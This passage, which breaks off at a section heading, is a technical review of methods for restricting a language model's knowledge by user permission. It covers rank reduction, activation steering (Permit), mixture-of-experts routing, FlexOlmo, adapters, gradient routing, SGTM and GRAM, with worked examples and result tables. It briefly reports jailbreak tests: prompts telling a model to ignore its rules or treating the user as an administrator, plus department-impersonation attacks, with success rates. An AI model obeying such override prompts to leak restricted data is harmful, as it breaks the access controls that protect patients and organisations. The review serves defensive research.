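But the model didn't have much knowledge to lose. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the original Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 47.5% on the full MMLU. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and removing all of the model's knowledge would lower its average by only about 22.5 points. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 74.2% and could lose about 49 points. A method that pushes a weak model towards guessing may not work on a strong one, which probably has more ways to reach the same answer.

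Multiple-choice scores can also drop for reasons other than lost knowledge. A model might retain the chemistry knowledge but become worse at choosing the letter of the correct option. A search over hundreds of combinations may find one that happens to fail on the questions used in the search. A provider should repeat the test with new questions and ask for written answers too.

Real roles would need finer distinctions. A provider would want to restrict virology without stopping the model from explaining other biology, such as photosynthesis. Each profile might also need its own search, because a reduction that suppresses chemistry may interact with one that suppresses cybersecurity when the provider applies both. Each reduction changes the signals that reach later blocks.

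### Does a lower rank put a fact out of reach?

Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated queries and prompt searches can't recover a suppressed capability unless the allocator grants more privilege. This is hard to reconcile with their impact statement, where they accept that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may recover suppressed capabilities, and the evidence supports the impact statement better.

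A layer can do less at a lower rank, but we can't tell from the mathematics which facts the model loses, because singular value decomposition orders the terms by size, not by topic. In the example above, the layer at g = 1 would lose a virology answer that depended on the difference between the two inputs but keep one that depended on their total. Rauba and colleagues say there is no reason to believe that a single rank corresponds to a particular capability.

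They also probed the model's internal signals for suppressed knowledge, but did this on the bracket task, which involves no facts about the world to recover. There are also theoretical limits on how much any representation can withhold and still be useful for its intended task.

The method could still offer protection when customers want their own copy of a model. The provider could delete the unused rows and columns before handing it over, leaving no setting for the customer to turn back up. The customer could try to restore the removed capability by fine-tuning, and the work required would depend on what the remaining terms contained.

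### Permit changes the signals between layers

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) changes the signals that pass between the model's layers and leaves its weights unchanged. The method is mainly for information that is already in the prompt. For example, a hospital's assistant might retrieve a complete patient record when the user may see only part of it.

Sun and colleagues first compared models' internal signals on the same question and record, with and without a system prompt describing the user's permissions. The signals formed separate clusters for different roles, and stronger permissions shifted them further in similar directions. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each signal consists of 4,096 numbers, but 17 directions accounted for 80% of the variation between permissions, and 220 accounted for 95%.

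This suggests a small intervention could have a large effect. It is weaker evidence that the model understands permissions, because system prompts about different roles contain different words, which would change the signals even if it didn't.

Permit intervenes at one layer in the main experiments. It measures the signal h along 32 learned directions, adjusts those measurements for the user's permission, and adds the change back:

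h′ = h + α Rᵀ(ψ(Rh) − Rh)

R contains the directions, ψ is the adjustment, and α controls its strength. The better of two versions, called "offset", uses ψ(z) = Wz + b, with a different W and b for each permission.

Suppose the signal has three numbers, h = (3, 1, 2), and there is one direction, R = (1, 0, 0), so Rh = 3. If the adjustment for the lowest permission changes 3 to −1, the difference is −4. Permit uses α = 0.5, so it adds half the difference, −2, along R, which gives h′ = (1, 1, 2). If the adjustment for the highest permission leaves 3 unchanged, the signal stays the same.

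The other version, called "gated", multiplies each measurement by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, even a gate very close to 0 only halves the signal along that direction, from 3 to about 1.5. This version can weaken a signal but can't remove it, which may be one reason it leaked more.

All permissions share the same directions, and each adds only 1,056 numbers of its own. Outside software can choose which set of numbers to use based on the user's login, and nothing the user types can change that choice.

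### How well Permit works

The tests used a collection of hospital documents for four roles: medical practitioners, accountants, logistics administrators and human resource managers. Sun and colleagues gave each role four access levels, so the system combined unordered roles with ordered levels.

In their example, a user asks for a patient's name, gender, age, ID number, telephone number and address. At the first level, the model's answer includes only that the visit concerned health. The second level adds age, gender and symptoms, the third adds the name, and the fourth adds the telephone number and address but still omits the ID number. The fourth-level answer also describes a growth as diagnosed by doctors, although the record describes it only as suspected.

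The table compares Permit with an uncontrolled model, a model with the rules in its prompt, and ControlNet, an earlier method that also alters internal signals. F1 measures how well the facts in an answer match the permitted ones, and leakage is the share of answers containing a restricted fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
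| No control | 0.853 | 96.8% | 0.773 | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.832 | 9.0% | 0.538 | 42.2% |
| ControlNet | 0.616 | 1.0% | 0.617 | 17.7% |
| Permit, offset | 0.828 | 0.0% | 0.804 | 2.5% |
| Permit, gated | 0.819 | 0.1% | 0.711 | 11.0% |

Permit's offset version leaked least on both models and kept most of the permitted information. On Llama, it took about a hundredth of a second longer than putting rules in the prompt. Sun and colleagues also attacked the Llama model with prompts that told it to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator. Under these attacks, leakage was 14.0% with rules in the prompt and 1.0% with the offset version.

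Sun and colleagues detected leaks by matching strings, so their leakage scores could miss an answer that gave a restricted diagnosis in different words. The test was also fairly small. Each access level had about 3,000 questions, with a tenth reserved for testing. Even if none of 300 answers leaks, the true leak rate could be as high as 1%.

When a record has separate fields, an ordinary program that deletes the ID number before the record reaches the model is more reliable than Permit. Permit is more useful when restricted facts are scattered through a doctor's notes, where a program might not find them all. Sun and colleagues recommend it as an addition to existing access controls and offer no formal guarantee.

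The results also provide little evidence about restricting what a model learned in training. The hospital assistant had to avoid repeating facts from a record in its context, whereas a model with restricted virology knowledge would have to avoid using what is in its weights. Permit restricts the model's behaviour but leaves those weights unchanged, so anyone who has a copy of the model can remove the adjustment.

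The same research group had tried a simpler method in January, in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They used five company departments as roles, with none ranked above another, and averaged the model's internal signals for each department to get an "anchor". When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the signal is from the anchor for the user's department. The model answers if the distance is small and refuses if it is large. If the distance is in between, the software pushes the signal towards the user's anchor and away from the others.

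This requires no fine-tuning, but it is less secure. When users pretended to belong to another department, 8% to 10% of their attacks succeeded, compared with 28% to 31% when the department's rules were only in the prompt. The method also adds a separate push for each department the user doesn't belong to, so a company would probably have to recalibrate it as it added departments.

Zhang and colleagues chose to change signals partly because they think dividing a model's parameters by permission is impractical. They argue that restricted knowledge is too entangled with general abilities to separate without damaging the model. This reasonably describes a model after ordinary training, but a developer who can choose the architecture or change the training may be able to keep some of that knowledge separate from the start.

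## Do mixture-of-experts models and add-on modules give separable parts?

Many recent language models already come in parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain dozens of small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Developers adopted this design to save computing power, since it lets them add parameters without using all of them on every token. The design doesn't require the experts to divide knowledge by subject, so a provider may not be able to withhold virology or cybersecurity by switching off one expert.

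### How the model chooses its experts

An ordinary transformer block has two parts. Attention passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with a set of experts and a router, which scores every expert for the current token. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, write the layer's output for a token x as

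y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the largest weights

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is its weight. The layer doesn't run the other experts at all.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. For the token "virus", the router might produce these scores:

| Expert | Score | Weight | Weight with expert 1 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | none |
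| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Normally the output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). If the provider switches off expert 1, the router selects experts 2 and 3, and the output becomes 0.67 E₂(x) + 0.24 E₃(x). The model still answers, and how much virology it has lost depends on what experts 2 and 3 have learned. Real layers have many more possible substitutes. Among open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer per token, and OLMoE uses eight of 64.

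### Why a router has no reason to respect an access boundary

The router is trained on the same prediction loss as the rest of the model. If sending virology tokens to an expert that also handles recipes lowers the loss, training makes that routing more likely. A model that spreads virology across forty experts can predict text as well as one that keeps it in a single expert, so the loss does not favor keeping virology in one place.

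Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalises the router for sending too few tokens to some experts. This makes a dedicated virology expert even less likely. In a model like OLMoE, each token goes to 8 of 64 experts, so a perfectly balanced expert handles 12.5% of tokens. Virology made up 0.25% of tokens in the training mixture for Roland and colleagues' dual-use tests. An expert reserved for virology would therefore get a fiftieth of its balanced share, and the load-balancing loss would push unrelated tokens into it.

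### What experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed for years about what experts specialise in. *OpenMoE* (2024), a paper on an early open family of these models, found that routing depends closely on the identity of the token and settles early in training. If so, the token "virus" would go to much the same experts in a biology paper and in a report on malware. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes another view, that experts specialise in broad subjects such as coding or biology.

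Wang and colleagues conclude that experts in mixture-of-experts models do not specialise by subject. They sorted the exam questions in MMLU into nine domains, with virology in one and computer security in another, and recorded which experts the router favoured for each. For each pair of domains, they divided the number of favoured experts the two shared by the total number favoured in at least one of them. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. With eight experts per token, that means two domains typically shared seven or eight of their favoured experts.

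This probably overstates the sharing. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever their subject. Their qualitative analysis is also consistent with some specialisation, since the experts that all domains shared mostly handled syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less central ones handled subject knowledge.

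Experts don't divide neatly even between languages with different alphabets, which should be among the easiest distinctions for a router to make. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts had a measurable language preference, but only about a quarter did in a Nemotron model. Many experts in both models served both languages.

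Where experts do specialise, their specialities are often narrower than a subject. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into features that people can describe. It found separate experts for Java, front-end web code, geometry, and arithmetic and polynomials. GPT-5.5 judged that 86.7% of the sampled feature descriptions for the Java expert concerned Java. This shows what the expert mostly does, but not whether the model could write Java without it. *The Expert Strikes Back* adds that experts in early layers deal with word forms, those in middle layers with syntax, those in deeper layers with subject knowledge and those in late layers with formatting. A provider trying to locate a model's virology knowledge would therefore have to find many narrow experts in several layers.

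Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer the most convincing way to reconcile these findings. They scored individual neurons within the experts by how strongly each neuron responded, how much weight the router gave its expert, and how large an effect its output had. They took the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons for each of nine groups of text, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, mostly in two formats.

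Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different groups and about 6% for neurons chosen at random. So these models organise knowledge by domain to some extent, but the neurons for one domain lie in experts that are also used for other domains.

### What switching off experts would do

Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest that a provider who switched off the experts most important to a domain would do a poor job of removing it. For each domain, they ranked neurons by importance and found the 10% of experts that held the most neurons from the top 1%. Those experts held between 53% and 84% of these top neurons, depending on the model. Switching them off would leave the remaining top neurons in place, and the router would send the domain's tokens to other experts.

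Performance in other domains would suffer too, because only 28% to 40% of a domain's top neurons were important to that domain alone. Some of the sharing was harmless for this purpose, because multiple-choice and written medical questions counted as separate domains. Zhou and colleagues also identified the experts with an unusually large share of a domain's exclusive neurons. The router sent these experts a larger share of that domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens, but only by 4 to 26 percentage points, so they also processed many tokens from other domains.

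Pruning experiments also suggest that whole experts are too coarse a unit. Zhou and colleagues removed the least important quarter of neurons from six models, which kept 91% to 98% of their performance on average. On one of them, GLM-4.7-Flash, choosing neurons across all the experts gave an average score 2.91 points higher than removing whole experts. They were trying to preserve every domain, so the results don't show that anyone could remove one domain on its own.

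A provider could instead try removing the neurons exclusive to a domain. Their importance rankings hardly changed between stages of post-training, so a map of these neurons made after pretraining should still be useful once the model has learned to refuse requests. But the model would already have learned the domain before the neurons were removed, and a little fine-tuning might let the remaining neurons restore the capability.

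### Giving each domain its own expert

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by assigning experts to domains before training. DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021, has one expert for each domain. Each text is routed by its label, so virology texts train the virology expert and no other expert. The provider can withhold virology by leaving that expert out.

DEMix's weakness is that its experts are all the same size and share no feed-forward core, so each has to learn basic grammar and common knowledge for itself. That is manageable for general web text, but in Roland and colleagues' dual-use data, virology had 40 million tokens and general text had 16 billion, 400 times as many. A virology expert would use much of its small dataset to relearn ordinary English.

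Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had their own experts. They measured performance with the compute ratio, the fraction of its training that a baseline model needed to reach the same loss. The baseline scores 1.0, and higher is better. DEMix scored 0.18 on the small topics with their experts active and 0.26 with them inactive, so a topic's own expert was no better than one trained on something else.

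DEMix also scored only 0.25 on the other 44 topics. A shortage of text can't easily explain that score, because the expert for those topics saw most of the stories. Some of the poor result may come from how Roland and colleagues set up the comparison. The design also has a weakness, because all domains train the shared attention layers, which could keep some virology knowledge after the provider removes the virology expert.

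### FlexOlmo's closed datasets

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems by starting every expert from a finished general model and freezing everything the experts share. It is meant to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data, and to let users leave out any contribution later.

The method starts with a 7-billion-parameter public model trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward networks to make a new expert, then trains the copy alongside the original. Only the new expert and its entry in the router change. Because the new expert starts as a copy, it doesn't have to learn English again, and training it alongside the public expert teaches it to work with that expert. In a smaller version with four experts, this joint set-up raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7.

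The router is a matrix with one row per expert. Each row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the expert owner's documents, and the owner then fine-tunes it. To combine the experts, Shi and colleagues stack the rows. Because the private experts were not trained against one another, they lower each one's score slightly, so that the router uses it only if its original score was clearly higher than the public expert's. To remove an expert, they delete its row and its weights. The router still selects which experts to use, but only from those the user is allowed to have.

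The full version has seven experts besides the public one, each trained on 50 billion tokens. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token. The table compares it with the public model and with ordinary models that Shi and colleagues trained further on a single dataset:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | News writing | Average of all task groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 42.4 |
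| Trained further on mathematics | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| Trained further on code | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Trained further on news | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 32.5 |
| FlexOlmo with all eight experts | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo keeps most of each specialist's skill without the specialists' losses elsewhere, but the separation does reduce performance somewhat. The smaller version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data together with twice the computing power. With the same computing power as FlexOlmo and half the data, the ordinary model averaged 46.3.

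When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at news writing and barely changed on unrelated tasks. They can guarantee that this removed the news dataset's contribution, because no other part of the model had trained on that dataset. This guarantee is much stronger than any a provider can give about a learned expert, and it counts against Zhang and colleagues' view that dividing parameters by permission is impractical.

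But the guarantee covers a dataset rather than a capability. Shi and colleagues filtered news articles out of the public model's training text, yet the model still scored 76.0 on news writing, almost as high as the news specialist. Leaving out the news expert can't remove a skill that the public model learned from other web pages. Mathematics is different, because the public model could hardly do any.

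Training one module can also teach skills meant for another. The model trained further on mathematics scored 15.8 on coding, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from the code dataset. The mathematics texts may have contained programs, or the reasoning may carry over to coding. Either way, a customer with the mathematics expert but no code expert could probably still use the model to write code. A provider therefore has to test what users can do with each combination of modules, rather than infer it from the dataset names.

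### Adapters for each role

A full expert for every domain is large. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a much smaller kind of module. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W intact and adds to it the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, which are the only parts trained. Rauba and colleagues instead weakened a model by removing terms from a similar product. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the product has rank 64, W has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together have about 524,000, or 3% as many.

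Suppose W has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). The virology adapter has B = (1, 0) as a column and A = (0, 2) as a row, so it adds a matrix with the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). The cybersecurity adapter adds one with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). For the input (1, 1), each user gets a different output from the same W:

| User | Adapters | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Public | none | (8, 8) |
| Virology laboratory | virology | (10, 8) |
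| Security team | cybersecurity | (8, 9) |
| Consultant for both | both | (10, 9) |

The server keeps one copy of W in memory and adds the right adapter for each request. As with Permit, software outside the model can choose the adapter based on the user's login. An adapter is also an object in Lampson's sense, so a simple program can check who may use it.

Adapters can also represent access levels. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each policy on the same private data. For example, one adapter reveals everything and another masks personal details. A key token in the user's request selects the policy, so a key shared by several people would be as hard to control as SudoLM's.

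*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested one adapter per access category, using pages from 21 websites and treating each site as a category. For each request, a separate program ranks the adapters by relevance and applies the highest-ranked one that the user is allowed to use. The test measured the model's perplexity when predicting the second half of a page from the first. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

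| Base model | All adapters allowed | Right adapter withheld | Best two adapters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Withholding the right adapter made predictions much worse. However, the adapters had been trained on these same pages ten times, so the test mostly measured memorization. In another experiment, Fleshman and colleagues deleted pages from a site's data and retrained that site's adapter on the rest. Perplexity on the deleted pages rose to between 11.9 and 25.8. This is good evidence that adapters can protect particular documents, but weaker evidence about general skills.

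The results in the last column suggest that combining adapters would serve the consultant poorly. The two most relevant adapters usually included the right one, but for three of the four models, combining them gave a worse result than using a wrong adapter alone. Adding adapters looks easy in the small example above because that example has only one layer. In a deep model, the virology adapter changes the signals that reach later layers, and the cybersecurity adapter was not trained on those changed signals.

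### Measuring what an unauthorised user gains

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compares three designs for serving users with several permissions. It defines a security domain as a set of records that all require the same credentials. "Activate" trains one adapter per domain and averages the active adapters' outputs. "Merge" combines the adapters' weights in advance for each set of domains that some user needs. "Union" trains a new adapter for each such set on all of its data.

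They define enforcement as correct when the model answers a user using only parameters that were trained on domains the user can access or that belong to no domain. All three designs meet this definition by construction, provided the software picks the right adapter.

To check a working system, they propose an audit. The auditor logs in as a user with access to a domain and asks questions about it, then logs in as a user without access and asks the same questions. The difference in performance is the utility gap:

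gap = | score with the permitted adapter − score with another domain's adapter |

If the laboratory's adapter answers 70% of virology questions correctly and the security team's answers 40%, the gap is 0.30. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that, for accuracy, a gap above 0.2 is enough to conclude that the control works. These were the average gaps for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters when users had access to two domains:

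| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news stories) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Only Union passed on all four datasets. The small gaps arose largely because authorised users got worse answers when the system combined adapters, so they don't mean that restricted data leaked. Activate's performance fell sharply with more than two domains, while Merge's declined more slowly.

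A large gap can be misleading too. Scores of 70% for the authorised user and 40% for the unauthorised user give the same gap as 35% and 5%, but in the first case the unauthorised user can still answer many of the questions. A provider that wants to restrict a capability should report the unauthorised user's score itself and compare it with the score of a model that never studied the subject.

The second measure uses membership inference attacks, which estimate whether a model was trained on a given text, for instance by checking how well it predicts that text. The auditor activates one domain's adapter and tries to tell its training texts from another domain's. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With only one domain active, the simplest attack scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against Llama on the four datasets above.

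Jayaraman and colleagues prefer this second measure because it stays high when the utility gap shrinks. They tested it on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions that they divided into ten artificial domains with very similar content. The strongest attack told the domains apart perfectly, but the utility gap was close to zero, so a user with the wrong adapter answered about as well as one with the right adapter. The attack's score matters more for a clinic protecting patient records, because it concerns particular texts. The utility gap is more relevant to a provider restricting virology, since a user who can answer the questions has the capability, whichever texts taught it.

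Adapters also don't restrict what the base model already knows. Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary pretrained models, whose frozen weights already held a great deal of public biology, so withholding the virology adapter leaves that knowledge in place. When Roland and colleagues compared adapters with modules trained alongside the base model, they avoided this problem by keeping the restricted domains out of the base model's training data. They caution that small adapters may lack the capacity to hold everything a model could learn about a domain during full-scale pretraining.

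### Storage, serving cost and combinations

The designs differ most in how they handle users with several permissions. With n restricted domains:

| Design | What the provider stores | What each token uses | Profiles it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | a full model per profile | one full model | those it has trained |
| Learned experts | one model | a few experts per layer | one |
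| DEMix | shared layers and one expert per domain | shared layers and one expert | one domain at a time |
| FlexOlmo | a public model and one large expert per domain | the public model and up to three experts | 2ⁿ |
| One adapter per domain | a base model and n small adapters | the base and the active adapters | 2ⁿ on paper, but quality falls when they combine |
| One adapter per combination | a base model and a small adapter per combination | the base and one adapter | those it has trained, up to 2ⁿ |

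Training a separate model for each access level is expensive, and the models may perform poorly because, as *DOMBA* points out, each can be left with too little data. Adapters and FlexOlmo's experts avoid the data problem because they all build on the same general model.

FlexOlmo's seven removable experts allow 128 (2⁷) profiles. Judging by the model's total size, each expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters. Processing a token would use 7 billion parameters for a user with only the public model and about 11 billion for a user with one extra expert, so serving restricted users would also take less compute.

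Adapters need far less space. Fleshman and colleagues' website tests used rank 64 on every linear layer, which gives a Llama-2-7B adapter about 160 million parameters, or 2.4% of the base model. (They report a figure below 0.1%, which doesn't fit the ranks they list.) Union's main drawback is repeated training. Four restricted domains have 15 combinations, and each domain belongs to eight of them, so a provider that supported every combination would train on the virology texts eight times.

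Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations than that. A provider with only the laboratory, the security team and the consultant would need just three adapters, and could change one domain without touching the others. Fleshman and colleagues found that retraining a single adapter after deleting a document was up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection. Under Union, however, the provider would have to retrain every adapter trained on that document.

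## Can pretraining confine a capability to removable parameters?

Developers who use adapters or experts for access control try to keep the restricted texts out of the shared model and train each domain separately. Another approach is to train one model on all the texts while controlling which parameters learn from each text. If this works, the model's knowledge of virology ends up in a known set of parameters that the provider can delete or switch off.

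Researchers have developed the idea in three steps. Gradient routing (2024) controlled where a model learns. Selective gradient masking (SGTM, December 2025) made it possible to delete the chosen parameters without badly damaging the rest. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM, July 2026) gave several domains their own switchable modules and trained them well enough to be useful to authorized users.

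### Choosing which weights learn

After a model predicts a piece of text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight, which tells it how a small change in that weight would change the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by numbers that depend on the text. In the simplest version, each weight has its own multiplier α:

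new weight = old weight − η × α × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Suppose η is 0.1, a general weight starts at 0.50, and a virology weight starts at 0.20. If a virology text produces gradients of 0.4 and −0.6 respectively, ordinary training would change the weights to 0.46 and 0.26. If α is 0 for the general weight and 1 for the virology weight, the general weight stays at 0.50 and only the virology weight changes, to 0.26.

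Both sets of weights still help predict the text, so a virology module can use the grammar that the general weights have already learned. This is the main difference from DEMix.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They used images of 0 to 4 to train one half of the 32 numbers and images of 5 to 9 to train the other half. A separate network given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained only on one set of digits could reconstruct the other set fairly well because the strokes are similar, so filtering the training data would not have achieved this.

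In a cruder test on virology, they chose 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and made a model with 0.7 billion parameters learn them mainly in 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts related to bioweapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so it damaged the whole model. After some repair training on web pages and a few steps on two of the biology texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web pages. The method had separated some of the biology, but only after repair training, which a provider would prefer to avoid.

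### Why unlabeled texts can end up in the right place

Filtering depends on labels, because a model learns from every restricted text the filter misses. Gradient routing appears to work better when labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, a model's tendency to learn unlabeled data in the same place where it has already learned labeled data of the same kind.

One experiment with gradient routing routed only predictions of the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal signals. Afterwards, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had not been routed. Another experiment tested whether gradient routing could remove the topic of forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. Whenever some of the forest stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed the topic better than filtering did, but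 it also made the model worse at other stories.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption happens in three stages. Training on labeled texts first creates useful features in the chosen parameters. Those features then help the model predict related unlabeled texts. This reduces the prediction error, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the model.

Suppose, as a simplification, that predicting a virology term requires a signal of 10 and that labeled texts have already trained the virology module to supply 8. When the model then trains on an unlabeled virology text, the remaining error is 2. If the core and the module learn equally fast, each adds 1, so deleting the module leaves the core with a signal of only 1. A filtered model trained on the same text has no module, so its weights have to learn the whole 10.

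The module must be switched on while the model processes the unlabeled text, or it can't reduce the error. It also needs enough labeled texts to learn the capability before the core does.

### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues had mostly blocked gradients as they passed through the signals between layers. This disrupts training by changing what every earlier layer learns, and it still lets restricted texts adjust some of the general weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces selective gradient masking (SGTM), which calculates all the gradients normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero.

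In one experiment, they tried to confine the biology in English Wikipedia to a small part of a model with 254 million parameters. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The training rules were:

| Text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | all | biology part only |
| Labeled as general | all except the biology part | all except the biology part |
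| Unlabeled | all | all |

The second rule trains the rest of the model to work without the biology part, so deleting that part does much less damage than deletion did in Cloud and colleagues' virology test.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much restricted knowledge leaked into the general weights by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. They withheld the labels from a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the parameters set aside for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked. For a model trained on filtered data, leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

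These results support absorption, and so do the gradients. When Shilov and colleagues turned off all masking and showed the trained model more text, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the Spanish part than English text did. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages. They think the direction of those updates may explain why so little Spanish leaked, but they didn't test this.

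Spanish is easier to separate from English than biology is from medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, each loss is expressed as the amount of compute an ordinary model would need to match it. With its biology parameters deleted, the SGTM model was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. Models trained on filtered data reached 4% to 5%, probably because articles filed under other subjects also contain biology. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the SGTM model matched an ordinary model trained with 62% of the compute. The figure was 93% when a filter removed only biology articles and 33% when it removed the related subjects too. On general topics, SGTM's compute penalty was about 5%.

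This suits a provider that wants to remove biology from everyone's model better than one that wants to offer it to a laboratory. Even with the biology part switched on, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, because the small reserved part couldn't learn the subject well by itself. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged that part and let biology texts update some shared weights, the figure rose to 70%, but the figure after deletion also rose, to 12%. A partitioned model has to be good at a domain for one user and bad at it for another, and these results show that the two aims conflict.

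### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM, which Roland and colleagues introduced for access control, lets the developer adjust this trade-off. It adds small feed-forward networks, the auxiliary modules, beside the main feed-forward network in each layer. The layer adds up the outputs of the modules that are switched on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is module i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. E₁ is the core feed-forward network, so m₁ is always 1. In the main experiment, the other four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's specialised code. The customers in the earlier example would get these settings:

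| User | Core | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Virology laboratory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security team | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consultant for both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As with adapters, the login software can choose the row. GRAM has no router, so when the provider switches off the virology module, the model drops that module's term from the sum and doesn't send virology questions to another module.

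During training, the label on each batch of text determines which modules are on and which parameters are updated. These choices also vary randomly from batch to batch, according to two probabilities, p_cr and p_as. In the table below, "Core" includes the attention layers and everything else that all users share. The last column gives the probabilities for the 800-million-parameter model.

| Batch | Switched on | Updated | Probability |
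|---|---|---|---|
| General text | core | core | 1 − p_cr = 0.8 |
| General text | core and one random module | core and that module | p_cr = 0.2 |
| Virology text | core and virology module | virology module only | 1 − p_as = 0.5 |
| Virology text | core and virology module | core and virology module | p_as = 0.5 |

Roland and colleagues call p_cr "core robustness". If modules never processed general text, switching one on could make the model worse at everything else. They call p_as "auxiliary spread", because it controls how much of what the model learns from a restricted domain may spread into the core.

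In the 800-million-parameter model, the general-purpose weights were frozen only half the time when the model learned from virology text, although Anthropic's summary of the research describes them as frozen every time. Roland and colleagues also trained that model on virology about three times as often as its share of the data would suggest. Half of three is 1.5, so the general-purpose weights probably received more updates from virology text than an ordinary model's weights would have. If virology still stays mostly out of them, freezing can't be the whole explanation, and the active virology module must also leave them less to learn, as absorption predicts.

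GRAM therefore can't guarantee, as FlexOlmo does, that no shared parameter has trained on a removed dataset. Under the military labeling rule described earlier, GRAM's core would carry the labels of all four restricted domains. Judging whether the core is safe to give to the public requires measuring how much it learned from those domains.

### What the compute ratio measures

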